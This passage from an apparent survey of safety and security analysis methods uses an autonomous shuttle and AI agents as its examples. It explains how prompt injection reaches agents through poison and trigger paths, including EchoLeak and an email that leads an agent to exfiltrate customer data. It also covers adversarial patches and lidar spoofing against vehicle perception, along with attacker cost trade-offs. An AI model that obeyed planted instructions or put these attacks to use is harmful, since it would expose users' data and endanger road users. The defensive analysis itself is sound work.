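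They also judged the exercise themselves and report no tests on drones, so "succeeds" means that an attack seemed likely to work. Both teams reasoned from system theory, so both could have missed any hazard that this approach tends to hide. The wargame still shows that a second team with little knowledge of the design can find a missing hazard and a missing protection. The shuttle operator could repeat the exercise in a day by having colleagues who did not design the maintenance agent try to get a defective shuttle back on the road.

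### In-car assistants

The most serious loss is obvious in the maintenance example, but the losses are more varied for an assistant that talks to a driver. *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* (Stappen et al., 2026) proposes a method called AgentHeLLM for language-model assistants in cars. It adapts the car industry's TARA instead of STPA, but it also separates what people could lose from how an attack works. The paper criticises an earlier OWASP list of ten threats to agents for mixing the two. An engineer cannot tell from the термin "memory poisoning", for instance, whether the driver's privacy, peace of mind or beliefs are at risk.

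AgentHeLLM has seven categories of things to protect, inspired by the Universal Declaration of Human Rights:

- life and bodily health
- mental and emotional well-being
- privacy and personal data
- knowledge, thought and belief
- material and economic resources
- reputation and dignity
- social relationships and trust.

An assistant stuck in a loop could bombard the driver with questions on a motorway. Research cited by Stappen and colleagues suggests that distraction can last up to 27 seconds after a voice interaction ends. An analyst who considered only crashes would miss two other risks. A rule planted in the assistant's memory could make it send out the car's location whenever the temperature passed 25°C, and the assistant could announce an appointment with a psychiatrist in front of the driver's colleagues.

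To find attacks, the team draws a graph of actors (such as people and agents) and data sources (such as a mailbox or the assistant's memory). Arrows show who can read, write, start a conversation or reply. A "poison path" carries malicious content to the victim, and a "trigger path" causes the victim to take it in. In EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the poison was an email in the user's inbox, and the trigger was any harmless question that made Copilot retrieve it.

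For the maintenance agent, the poison path runs from the public form through the ticket database to the agent, and the trigger might be a nightly job that reads new tickets. The team can block the path or the trigger, for example by having the agent read only tickets that a mechanic has accepted. Stappen and colleagues also provide a free tool that searches such a graph for the attack that takes the least effort, including the effort needed for any triggers.

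Messages between agents need particular attention. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for these messages, authenticates the sender but leaves the receiving agent to check the content. It also does not distinguish between instructions from humans and instructions from other agents. If a brake supplier's agent could send messages to the shuttle operator's agent, someone who compromised the supplier could use its valid credentials to send malicious content.

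AgentHeLLM shows that a path exists but not how likely anyone is to use it, because it treats every link as equally easy to exploit. It also assumes a fixed set of agents, and Stappen and colleagues have not yet validated it on production systems.

### Criticisms of STPA-Sec

Yu et al. acknowledge that methods based on STPA do not evaluate the scenarios they find, although companies have limited resources for dealing with them. The shuttle team could easily end up with 50 scenarios for one agent. It can sort them by severity, because each one leads back to a loss, but it needs a separate rating of attack feasibility to rank them further. Proponents can reply that a constraint such as the signed test record is worth having however likely an attack is, since it also prevents accidents. That is convincing when the constraint is cheap, but it doesn't help a manager decide whether to pay for a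 third sensor.

STPA-Sec is also weak on confidentiality. Yu et al. give two reasons: analysts examine what a command does but not the channel that carries it, and they may leave out anything that plays no part in control. For example, the loops drawn for the maintenance agent have no row for the company that hosts the language model, although every ticket, with its medical details, may pass through that company's computers. Schmittner, Ma and Puschner made a similar criticism in 2016, as did Torkildson, Li and Johnsen in 2019.

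Several researchers have modified the method in response. *STPA-SafeSec* (Friedberg, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2017) combines the safety and security versions in one framework. According to Yu et al., it adds security constraints and maps the abstract control structure to real components. At the depot, the arrow labelled "brake-test records" would map to a test rig, a wireless network and a database, each of which an attacker might reach.

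Yu et al. replace the control structure in STPA-Sec with a map of data flows. They tried both STPA-Sec and the data-flow version on a digital car key, a smartphone that unlocks a car over Bluetooth. STPA-Sec gave the scenario "smartphone's software is modified maliciously", while the data-flow version gave three that were more specific: the phone skips encryption but reports success, uses a forged key, or runs an altered algorithm.

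Their comparison also suggests that the weakness is less serious than critics say. Using STPA-Sec, the researchers found that a user's account name and password could leak during registration and that someone could eavesdrop on the connection, because they had listed leaks of sensitive information as a system-level vulnerability at the start. The same researchers carried out both analyses, so knowledge from one may have helped with the other. A team that includes a privacy loss from the start and adds a data-flow diagram for it can probably use the ordinary method for everything else.

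The most serious criticism may be that STPA-Sec depends heavily on what the analysts already know about attacks. Its prompts come from safety engineering, and Schmittner, Ma and Puschner found that it gave too little guidance on deliberately caused scenarios. The prompt "given when unsafe" helps the shuttle team find the dangerous command, but the method doesn't mention hidden text in tickets. Blue's record in the wargame also supports this criticism.

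Some approaches add structure to the search for attacks. *Application of STPA-Sec for analyzing cybersecurity of autonomous mining systems* (2019), an MIT thesis, combined the method with attack trees for driverless haul trucks and the shovels that load them. The combination did better, both on process and on the quality and quantity of threats found, than any single method from the car industry's SAE J3061 guidebook. It also made the scenarios easier to trace. *SAFE and Secure* instead combines a model of the adversary with a classification of faults by their effects. An analyst can then ask what would happen if a test result were late or false before considering the cause. Both approaches still need someone who knows about attacks on AI, although a catalogue such as ATLAS can supply some of that knowledge.

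A team might also ask a language model to suggest scenarios. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that performs STPA with a language model and reports the results of applying STPA to the tool itself. The hazards included unlogged model calls, reports released with unresolved validation errors, and a tampered system description that steered the analysis. If the shuttle team uses such a tool, it should control who can edit the shuttle's description and have a person check the hazards and scenarios against the real design. Otherwise, an attacker could remove the public fault-report form from the description, and the tool would have no basis for suggesting that tickets might contain hidden instructions.

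## Combining attacks and faults in tree models

Tree models show which events must happen together, and analysts can attach a number to each event. This helps them estimate how likely the shuttle's camera and lidar are to miss the same person, which neither worksheets nor STPA-Sec can show.

### Types of tree

*Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) surveys 14 ways of modelling safety and security together, most of them based on trees. Engineers developed fault trees in the early 1960s, and attack trees, their security counterpart, followed in the 1990s. The top event of an attack tree is the attacker's goal, and the lowest events, or leaves, are single steps such as stealing a password. In both kinds of tree, gates connect the events. The event above an AND gate occurs if all the events below it occur, while the event above an OR gate occurs if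 at least one does.

Researchers have extended attack trees in several ways:

- An attack-defence tree adds countermeasures, attached to the steps they hinder.
- An attack-fault tree has both attack steps and accidental failures as leaves.
- An attack-fault-defence tree contains attacks, failures and countermeasures.

As in an ordinary fault tree, the minimal cut sets are the smallest combinations of leaves that cause the top event.

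### A tree for the shuttle

All the numbers in this attack-fault tree are invented. A patch is a printed pattern that hides its wearer from the camera network, and spoofing means sending the lidar false signals.

- **The shuttle fails to brake (AND)**
  - **Camera misses (OR)**
    - random fault, probability 0.001
    - patch attack, cost $5,000
    - backdoor, cost $50,000
  - **Lidar misses (OR)**
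    - random fault, probability 0.001
    - spoofing, cost $20,000

The tree assumes that the random faults are independent and that an attack always works once the attacker has paid for it. Each of the three camera events can combine with either lidar event, so there are six minimal cut sets:

| Camera misses because of | Lidar misses because of | Attacker's cost | Chance of failure to brake |
|---|---|---:|---:|
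| Random fault | Random fault | $0 | 1 in a million |
| Patch | Random fault | $5,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Random fault | Spoofing | $20,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Patch | Spoofing | $25,000 | Certain |
| Backdoor | Random fault | $50,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Backdoor | Spoofing | $70,000 | Certain |

An attacker would consider only three of these combinations, because the others cost more for the same result. If the attacker spends nothing, the chance of failure in each encounter is one in a million. A patch costs $5,000 and raises the chance to one in a thousand. A patch combined with spoofing costs $25,000 and makes failure certain.

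Suppose the maker improves the lidar so that spoofing costs $60,000. Certainty now costs $65,000, but $5,000 still buys a one-in-a-thousand chance, because that option never needed spoofing. Adding the same $40,000 to the cost of a patch would protect the shuttle better:

| Chance of failure to brake | Original cost | Spoofing raised to $60,000 | Patch raised to $45,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in a million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
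| 1 in 1,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Certain | $25,000 | $65,000 | $65,000 |

### Why a single score misleads

A fault tree of the shuttle would give only the one-in-a-million chance of failure, and an attack tree would give only the $25,000 an attacker needs to be certain of success. Neither would show that spending $5,000 makes the failure a thousand times more likely, because that option combines an attack with a fault.

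The team could give every attack a probability and calculate one total, but it would have to guess how often people will attack. It would also have to choose between two ways of calculating an OR gate. Kolb and colleagues explain that fault tree analysts calculate the probability that at least one event happens, whereas attack tree analysts take the highest of the events' probabilities. For independent events with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, the fault tree method gives 0.28 and the attack tree method gives 0.2. The fault tree method suits faults, which can all occur by chance, and the attack tree method suits an attacker who tries only the best option.

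### Finding the best trade-offs

Listing the options by hand works for six cut sets but not for a large system. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2024), in *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes*, gives a fast way to find every option that no other option beats on both cost and probability. Economists call such a set a Pareto front. The method has four steps:

1. Put the faults and attacks in order, according to which faults the attacker will have seen before choosing each attack.
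2. Convert the tree into a binary decision diagram, a flow chart that asks whether each event has happened until the answers settle whether the system fails.
3. Work back from the ends of the chart. At a fault, average the chances of success on the two branches, weighted by the fault's probability. At an attack, keep both the option of paying for it and the option of not paying.
4. At every point, discard any option that costs at least as much as another without giving a better chance, or gives a lower chance for the same money.

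The order of faults and attacks matters because an attacker who can see which components have faults can avoid spending money on the others. In Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's small example, a system has two components and shuts down if either one stops. A component stops only if it has a fault and someone attacks it. Each has a fault with probability 0.5, and each attack costs 10. An attacker who can't see the faults has to attack both components, spending 20, for a 75% chance of success. An attacker who can see them needs to attack only one faulty component, and so gets the same chance for at most 10, or 7.5 on average.

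The maximum cost matters to someone who plans one attack on a fixed budget, while the average cost matters to someone who attacks many similar systems, so their best options can differ. In the original shuttle tree, an attacker could spend $5,000 on a patch in every encounter and succeed once in a thousand times. Spending $25,000 in one encounter out of five costs the same on average but succeeds 20% of the time. A safety team worried about repeated attacks on the fleet should therefore concentrate on how much an attacker must spend to be certain of success in a single encounter.

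An attacker who can see when spray has blinded the lidar and can get a patch at short notice can spend even less by waiting for that fault. The attacker then pays $5,000 in only one encounter in a thousand, an average of about $5 per encounter, for the same one-in-a-thousand chance.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg tested the method on a published model of an oil pipeline, measuring each attack by the time it would take. In 80 milliseconds, the calculation narrowed 2³¹ possible strategies (about two billion) to four worth considering for an attacker with a fixed amount of time. Doing nothing gave a 0.2% chance of a leak, an attack taking 541 units of time gave about 5%, and one taking 546 made a leak certain. An attacker with time for the 541-unit attack would almost always choose the 546-unit one instead, which a single score for the pipeline would not show.

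### Adding defences

In an attack-fault-defence tree, a countermeasure can stop an event from spreading up the tree, but the countermeasure may also fail. Suppose the shuttle has a spoofing detector that is out of order 1% of the time and otherwise always works. At the original prices, combining a patch with spoofing now succeeds in about 1.1% of encounters instead of always, because it works only if the detector is out of order or the lidar has a random fault. The attacker can no longer guarantee success at any price without also disabling the detector, so the team should add that attack to the tree.

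In *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees*, Soltani, Diale and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of tree to a cloud service that the Argentine company Ascentio Technologies was developing to control satellites from the ground. The top event was a failure to send commands or receive satellite data correctly and reliably. The researchers listed 22 cut sets and the defences that would block each one. A defence labelled "Seg" would block ten of the cut sets, each a pair of related attack steps, and six cut sets had no defence.

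That list is useful even without probabilities, and the study used none. However, it needs checking, because one supposedly minimal cut set combines "Pass", "Uname" and "HE", while "HE" also appears alone as a cut set with no defence. The defence listed against the combination therefore cannot stop "HE" from causing the top event. The study analysed a design and did not test the defences.

### Trees for image classifiers and AI agents

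*Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (Yamaguchi, 2023) presents attack trees for adversarial examples against three image classifiers, which recognised road signs, diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays and identified items of clothing. Some leaves represented methods of making adversarial examples, and others represented ordinary steps such as putting stickers on a sign. The experiments measured how often each of 13 methods fooled a classifier, using 50 test images.

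In the trees for the clothing classifier, adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist altered images, raised the calculated probability of a successful attack by about half. It stopped most attacks that relied on a copy of the model or knowledge of its internals. But one attack that repeatedly queried the model became more effective, and query attacks were rated the easiest in the tree. Limiting the number of queries cut the probability to about 1/37 of its original value, and using both defences cut it to about 1/80.

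These figures depend heavily on judgement. Yamaguchi gave query attacks a weight of 0.6 in trees that included them, and set the probabilities of the ordinary steps between 0.01 and 0.1. Different weights could make adversarial training look beneficial. Query limits would do little to stop an attacker who had already stolen a copy of the shuttle's network.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) uses attack-defence trees to model attacks on a healthcare assistant built on a language model. The attackers' goals are to interfere with medical procedures, leak patient records and make the service unavailable. On each path, a sequential AND gate joins the preconditions to the attack itself and requires them to happen in order. To leak records, for instance, an attacker must first get into the channel that carries prompts, then inject instructions. The defences make a step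 harder but do not remove it from the tree. Many attacks pass through a few shared points, where one defence could hinder several of them.

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) is a method for AI agents that uses trees with four levels. Each tree starts with a harmful outcome and breaks it down into objectives, techniques and specific routes through the system. Each objective takes the likelihood of its easiest route. The outcome takes the lowest likelihood among its objectives, because all of them must succeed. The analysts then combine this likelihood with the impact to get a risk score from 1 to 9.

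Their example is a developer who runs a booking website and uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to answer customers' emails. A malicious customer sends an email with hidden instructions to fetch other customers' details and send them out. The attack has two objectives, controlling the agent and getting the data out:

| Protection | Controlling the agent | Getting data out | Risk |
|---|---|---|---:|
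| Default settings | High | High | 9 |
| Commands run in a sandbox with no network access | High | High | 9 |
| List of permitted email recipients, and removal of suspicious links from replies | High | Low | 3 |

The sandbox, an isolated environment for running commands, doesn't help because the agent's messaging tool runs outside it. The agent can still email the data, or put it in the web address of an image that the developer's chat program loads automatically. These routes are under an OR gate in the tree, so blocking one leaves the others open. The controls that work block the harmful action even if hidden text influences the agent, as the signed brake-test record does for the shuttle's maintenance agent.

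MATRA also covers accidents. In one example, a developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, but the agent leaves out the word "unpaid" and cancels the paid ones too. Van hamme and colleagues rate this risk at 6 and reduce it to 3 by giving the agent read-only access to the database. They also suggest requiring a person to confirm each change, which may be more practical because read-only access would prevent the agent from cancelling any bookings at all.

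The likelihoods are expert judgements about one modelled installation, and nobody attacked a live system to check them. Van hamme and colleagues warn that the scoring rule may underestimate risk when several moderately likely routes interact, so they advise analysts to look at every feasible route, not only the easiest.

### Generating trees automatically

Large trees take a long time to draw and soon go out of date. *ThreatForest*, a 2026 system, uses language-model agents to draft attack trees during design. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) describes SAFT-GT, which builds attack-fault trees from a system that is already running. A safety expert draws the fault tree and marks the events that an attacker could cause. The tool identifies the software in use, looks up its published vulnerabilities and attaches matching attacks to those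 events. It then estimates the mean time to failure.

The researchers tested the tool on a laboratory quadcopter with three fault trees, one of which covered injury to a person. It found 77 relevant vulnerabilities and produced a combined tree of up to 1,845 nodes. A full run took about 15 minutes, which is fast enough to repeat after each software update. Most of that time was spent searching the vulnerability database.

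The tool's fast estimates are not necessarily accurate. Pekaric and colleagues say that the mean time to failure is useful only for comparing versions of the same system. A shorter time means that the hazard has become more likely, although they mistakenly state the reverse in one passage. They presented the tool to seven researchers with safety experience. Six considered it relevant overall, but only one rated it applicable and the rest were neutral. One researcher was sceptical of the calculated figures because many successful attacks go unrecorded.

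For the shuttle, SAFT-GT could find an outdated library on the update server. It would probably miss the adversarial patch and the doctored training images, because Yamaguchi found no list of adversarial examples equivalent to the public lists of vulnerabilities. The team would have to add branches for those two attacks by hand.

### Where trees fail for learned components

A leaf in a fault tree represents an event that either has happened or has not. This may suit a pump, but a camera network can detect a person late, lose them for three frames or report them with low confidence. The team has to decide how late counts as a miss. A half-second delay may be harmless at walking pace but fatal at full speed, so the same output could be a success in one tree and a failure in another.

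Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, compared a fault tree with a causal Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event can have several states and its probability depends on its causes. Their example was a driving system with two sensors, using realistic data that did not come from an actual vehicle. The fault tree predicted that removing dense traffic as a cause would eliminate missed objects. The network, which allowed for links between conditions and for misses with no listed cause, predicted that misses would fall to a little over a quarter of the original rate.

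Shared causes can also make a safety measure backfire. In another of their examples, weather affects both the brightness of an object and the camera's ability to detect it. In the data, bright objects are easier to detect, but mainly because of the weather. Brightening the images raised the miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%, while adjusting them towards medium brightness lowered it to 5.39%.

Analysts can model a known shared cause in a tree as one event connected to both branches. If heavy spray made the camera and lidar miss together in 1 encounter in 10,000, the shuttle's accidental risk would rise from 1 in a million to about 1 in 10,000. This works when spray either defeats both sensors or has no effect. If spray only makes misses more likely, a Bayesian network works better but needs more data.

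The numbers on the leaves are often little better than guesses. Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga (2023), in *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams*, point out that data for fault trees are hard to collect and that experts' checks of the trees are subjective. Attack costs are even harder to estimate, and a small change in a figure can alter which attacks appear to matter. In the shuttle tree, a patch always works, so nobody would pay for a backdoor. If patches worked only 60% of the time, a patch with spoofing would succeed in about 60% of encounters, and an attacker who wanted certain success would need the backdoor, at a total of $70,000. The backdoor could also affect every shuttle for a single payment, but the tree covers only one encounter and does not show this. The team should try a range of figures and see whether its choice of defence changes.

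Attackers can also respond to the defences. Pekaric and colleagues accept that, partly for this reason, researchers have not agreed on how to combine the probabilities of attacks and random failures. In 2021, Kolb and colleagues called the interaction between safety and security "still ill-understood". A tree contains only the attacks that the analysts knew about, at the prices they assumed. When spoofing becomes expensive, an attacker may look for an altered object that defeats both sensors, like the traffic cone that Cao and colleagues made. If such an object cost $15,000, it would be a cut set on its own, and adding $40,000 to the price of spoofing would no longer raise the amount an attacker must pay to be certain of success. Whenever the maker adds a defence, the security team should ask what an attacker would try next, add it to the tree and recalculate.

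## Analysing adversarial inputs to perception systems

In the shuttle's attack-fault tree, once an attacker had paid for a printed pattern, it always hid its wearer from the camera network. Real patterns work only at some distances and angles, and a vehicle can miss someone in several camera frames and still stop in time. The team therefore needs to work out when a pattern could lead to an injury. The car industry's standard for perception errors that occur without an attacker is a sensible place to start.

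### How ISO 21448 treats triggering conditions

A camera network can miss a pedestrian even though nothing is broken, perhaps because it never learned to recognise people in low sun. This kind of hazard is covered by ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), and not by ISO 26262, which deals with faults. ISO 21448 attributes such hazards to functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in a specification or limits on performance. A triggering condition is a circumstance in the surroundings that exposes an insufficiency. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is poor recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle.

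The standard also covers insufficiencies that cause hazardous behaviour only in combination with others, as when the shuttle's camera and lidar both miss someone.

According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), the triggering condition for a missed object can include the object's unusual appearance, so a jacket with an adversarial pattern would seem to qualify. But ISO 21448 excludes "cybersecurity threats", and its definition of misuse leaves out use intended to cause harm. A table in its introduction assigns attacks on "vehicle security vulnerabilities" to ISO/SAE 21434 and the effects of other road users and the weather to ISO 21448.

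None of these standards clearly covers an adversarial pattern. Nothing has failed, so ISO 26262 does not apply. The attacker has not broken into a computer, and Dede, Naydenov and colleagues point out in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* that an attacker may not need to. Yet someone put the pattern there on purpose. The shuttle's failure to detect a hospital visitor wearing the jacket would fall under ISO 21448 if the visitor wore it because they liked it, but arguably not if they wore it to fool the shuttle, even though the network would make the same mistake in both cases.

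The security team could reasonably treat the network's weakness as a vulnerability under ISO/SAE 21434, but that standard is mainly about managing risk and leaves specific attacks out of scope, according to *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021). Safety engineers may leave the weakness out of their analysis because ISO 21448 excludes security. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, cites this exclusion as the reason for not discussing security. ISO lists the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 as due for revision.

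The 2021 framework avoids the problem by using the ISO 21448 improvement process to evaluate attacks on sensors. The shuttle team can do something similar by keeping one record for each weakness that lists both natural and deliberate triggers, and sending the deliberate ones to the security team for its TARA.

### From a natural weakness to an attack

Safety engineers who follow ISO 21448 define the conditions in which the vehicle will operate, identify triggering conditions and turn them into test scenarios. They can add attackers in five steps:

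1. List the weaknesses already found for natural causes, for every sensor.
2. Ask which of these causes someone could produce at will.
3. State where the cause would be and how long it would last.
4. Follow the error through tracking, planning and braking.
5. Set a test, with a result that would count as failure.

The first three steps might give the shuttle team this table, in which all the entries are invented:

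| Natural cause | Sensor | How someone could produce it | Where and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | Camera | Aim a bright lamp at the lens | One place, for minutes |
| Unusual clothing | Camera | Wear a printed jacket | Wherever the wearer walks |
| Confusing background | Camera | Put up a poster behind a crossing | One crossing, until someone removes it |
| Dirt on the lens | Camera | Smear a parked shuttle | One shuttle, until its next cleaning |
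| Heavy spray | Lidar | Leave a garden sprinkler by the road | One place, for hours |
| Dense fog | Both | Not practical outdoors | None |

The lidar row matters because an attacker who can make spray no longer has to wait for rain.

The third step can greatly change how often a cause occurs. Suppose the network fails to detect people in front of a certain pattern, and the shuttles meet that pattern by chance in one encounter in a million. A fleet with 300,000 encounters a year would meet it about once every three years. But if someone sticks the pattern up behind a crossing that shuttles pass 200 times a day, and a person is crossing on one pass in ten, the camera could miss someone 20 times a day. With a lidar that misses 1 person in 1,000, the shuttles would fail to brake about once every 50 days.

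For the fourth step, the team needs to know how the software uses detections. A tracker usually accepts an object only after several detections in a row, and drops it after several consecutive misses. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, give settings of four detections and six misses for Baidu's Apollo software. At 5 metres per second and ten frames a second, the shuttle moves half a metre per frame. With Apollo's settings, its tracker would accept a pedestrian after 2 metres of detections and drop them after 3 metres of misses. If the shuttle brakes gently enough for standing passengers, at 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 5 metres to stop. A pattern that works only in the last 5 metres comes too late to prevent a stop that has already begun, unless the tracker drops the pedestrian and the shuttle releases the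 brakes.

Before making any patterns, the team can find out how many missed frames the shuttle tolerates. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a method that inserts errors into the perception results sent to vehicle control, then measures collisions and the smallest distance to other vehicles in simulation. If the shuttle stops safely after eight missed frames but not after nine, the criterion for the fifth step is that no pattern may hide a person for nine frames in a row before the shuttle has to brake.

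### Fooling a model and causing a collision

Researchers usually report the share of images or frames in which an attack fools a model. In a 2023 study, Wang and colleagues tested whether such attacks also make a vehicle break a traffic rule. They printed altered stop signs from earlier research, filmed them on a real road at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four detection models missed them at each distance. They then reproduced these miss rates in a driving simulator with tracking, planning and control software, at simulated speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour.

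The attacks fooled the models in 5% to 71% of cases, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign. In one example, the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and the model still detected the altered sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, so the tracker registered the sign in time for the car to stop.

The researchers then redesigned the attacks to work at the distances where a missed detection would matter. The rate of stop-sign violations rose by around 70 percentage points on average. Redesigning a T-shirt pattern meant to hide pedestrians raised simulated collisions from 47% of runs to 82%. At 25 miles per hour, the slowest speed tested, the original T-shirt caused collisions in about 7% of runs and the redesigned one in about 57%. The shuttle travels at less than half that speed and has a lidar, so these figures are not estimates for it. But they show that an attack that fails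 against the whole vehicle may succeed once the attacker learns the vehicle's braking distance, which anyone can measure by watching it stop.

Attackers can also make a vehicle react to something that isn't there. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red flower and put it on the T-shirts of simulated pedestrians. A single pedestrian never made the car stop in 10 runs. Two pedestrians, each wearing half of the pattern, had no effect while standing still, but stopped the car in up to half of the runs when they walked alongside it, which kept the pattern in view for longer. For the shuttle, the corresponding hazard is hard braking while passengers are standing.

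Even if an attack fails in all ten runs, its true success rate could be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. The shuttle team would need to see the attack fail about 60 times in a row to be equally confident that the rate is below 5%.

Researchers disagree about whether the rest of a vehicle's software reduces or amplifies perception errors. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a review of 237 papers by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, warns that errors can grow as they pass through sensor fusion and planning. The stop-sign results suggest that tracking removes many errors. Both can be true, because a tracker filters out brief errors but not lasting ones. The team should therefore record the longest run of missed frames as well as the average miss rate.

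### Tests on real vehicles

In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at a security conference in 2025, examined how widely such attacks work. The researchers tested four recent car models from major brands in the United States, using three published attacks designed to hide stop signs or 25-mile-per-hour signs. Since they didn't know how the cars' software worked, they created the attack patterns using two publicly available models. They drove each car past each sign three times at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park.

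Of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The other two, both against stop signs in the same car model, worked every time. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the attacks' inventors tested them on AI models the attacks had not been designed for. The 6.67% average understates the risk to the vulnerable car model, because an attacker could rent one and try patterns until one worked.

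Three of the four cars also kept detected signs in memory. After one of these cars had detected a sign for a second, the researchers could hide the sign for a minute and the car would still respond when it reached the sign's location. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, whereas a fake sign needs to be detected only once. When the researchers accounted for this memory, the success rates of some earlier attacks fell from a reported 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less. Memory would help the shuttle less, because pedestrians may have moved since it last detected them.

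These tests measured whether the car displayed the sign to its driver, so they don't show whether a car would have braked. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) argues more generally that recorded images can be used to compare perception, but a claim about driving also needs evidence of how commands, movement and later observations affect one another. Of the studies it reviewed, 107 compared sensors or perception, and only 34 measured safety outcomes.

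Some physical tests from 2026 come closer to real driving. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), researchers showed patterns on a phone screen to a test vehicle instructed to always go straight. The vehicle steered left, right and straight on as the patterns directed, and completed the attackers' whole sequence in both test environments. Its movements changed its camera's view as it drove, an effect that tests on recorded images cannot reproduce.

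Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, attached one of the redesigned stop-sign patterns to a real sign and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres away. The results depended strongly on distance:

| Distance to sign | Frames in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---:|
| 20–12 m | None |
| 12–8 m | 78% |
| 8–4 m | 100% |
| 4–1 m | 46% |

If a jacket had the same effect on the shuttle's camera, the shuttle would see the wearer clearly for 8 metres, or 16 frames. It would have room to stop if it started slowing as soon as it had tracked them, but if it waited until the last safe point, 5 metres away, it might have lost track of them. A rule to brake early would therefore protect against this jacket without any change to the network.

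Other recent work overcomes limitations of these attacks that a defender might have relied on. *MotionPatch* (2026) uses reconstructions of real driving scenes to design patterns for pedestrians who are walking and partly hidden, and reports that the patterns also worked in physical experiments with different lighting and movement. The shuttle team should therefore test its patterns on a moving dummy as well as a stationary one.

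### What defences achieve against attackers who adapt

Input filtering tries to remove or weaken a pattern before the model sees the image. Wu and colleagues compared filtering and adversarial training with their own defence, AdROD, which keeps generating slightly different versions of the detection model and combines their results. The attacker then has no single fixed model to design a pattern for. The table shows how often digitally added patterns succeeded:

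| Target and pattern | No defence | Adversarial training on stop signs | Filter that smooths sharp detail | Filter that finds and removes patches | AdROD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stop sign, ordinary | 73% | 19% | 52% | 73% | 20% |
| Stop sign, smooth | 38% | 9% | 41% | 38% | 15% |
| Person, rectangular | 69% | 68% | 56% | 64% | 17% |
| Person, square | 59% | 65% | 30% | 12% | 9% |

Adversarial training worked well for the kind of object used in training but barely helped with people, and it slightly increased the success of the square pattern. The shuttle maker would therefore have to train on patterns worn by pedestrians, and an attacker could still look for a kind of pattern the maker had left out. *Off the Rails* (2026) found a similar limit in driving planners. The planner that best resisted printed patterns, apparently because its training images were varied, was still highly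 vulnerable to direct changes to the image data.

How well the filters worked depended on what the pattern looked like. The patch remover stopped most square patterns on people but few rectangular ones. Making the stop-sign pattern smooth weakened the attack, but it also made the smoothing filter useless. An attacker who knows which filter the shuttle uses can choose a shape or texture that gets past it.

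Wu and colleagues also tested AdROD against attackers who knew how it worked but not the random numbers it would use. The attackers' best pattern succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 20% for one designed without that knowledge. This is encouraging, but the designers ran the test themselves and used stop signs. AdROD also needs about 13 times as much computing as the ordinary detector when it runs continuously. A lighter version starts the extra models only when a tracked object suddenly disappears. It could miss a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van already wearing the pattern, because the tracker would not have been following that pedestrian beforehand. All these defences can also affect accuracy on ordinary images, so the maker has to measure that effect.

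On a real vehicle travelling at 20 kilometres per hour, close to the shuttle's speed, AdROD cut the success of two printed stop-sign patterns from 76% and 72% of frames to 31% and 22%. Misses are not independent, because consecutive frames show the same pattern from nearly the same angle. The team therefore has to measure the chance of a long run of misses. Calculating it from the 31% average would assume independence and give a chance of less than one in a thousand for six misses in a row.

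About 85% of practitioners surveyed in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) named combining sensors as a defence against jamming and false signals, while 30% named adversarial training. For the shuttle, the lidar should do more than any of the image defences against a flat printed pattern, since ink barely changes a person's shape. To defeat both the camera and the lidar, the attacker has to add spray, false lidar signals or a specially shaped object like the traffic cone made by Cao and colleagues.

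That makes an attack harder, but attackers are adapting to this defence as well. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) describes a way to design objects that fool both camera-only detectors and detectors that combine camera and lidar. The method needs only the detectors' confidence scores, so the attacker doesn't have to know how the detectors work internally. There is still little evidence on how well such attacks work on the road. In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that only a few examined combined sensors and that real-world testing was limited. They simulated their own attack, which used an infrared laser and false lidar signals to make the perception system detect an object that was not there.

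The second sensor also gives an attacker another way to make the shuttle brake. Either the camera or the lidar can trigger the brakes, so someone who wants to throw standing passengers off their feet has to fool only one of them. The team should therefore test each pattern twice, once with a dummy in the road to see whether the shuttle stops, and once with the road clear to see whether it keeps going.

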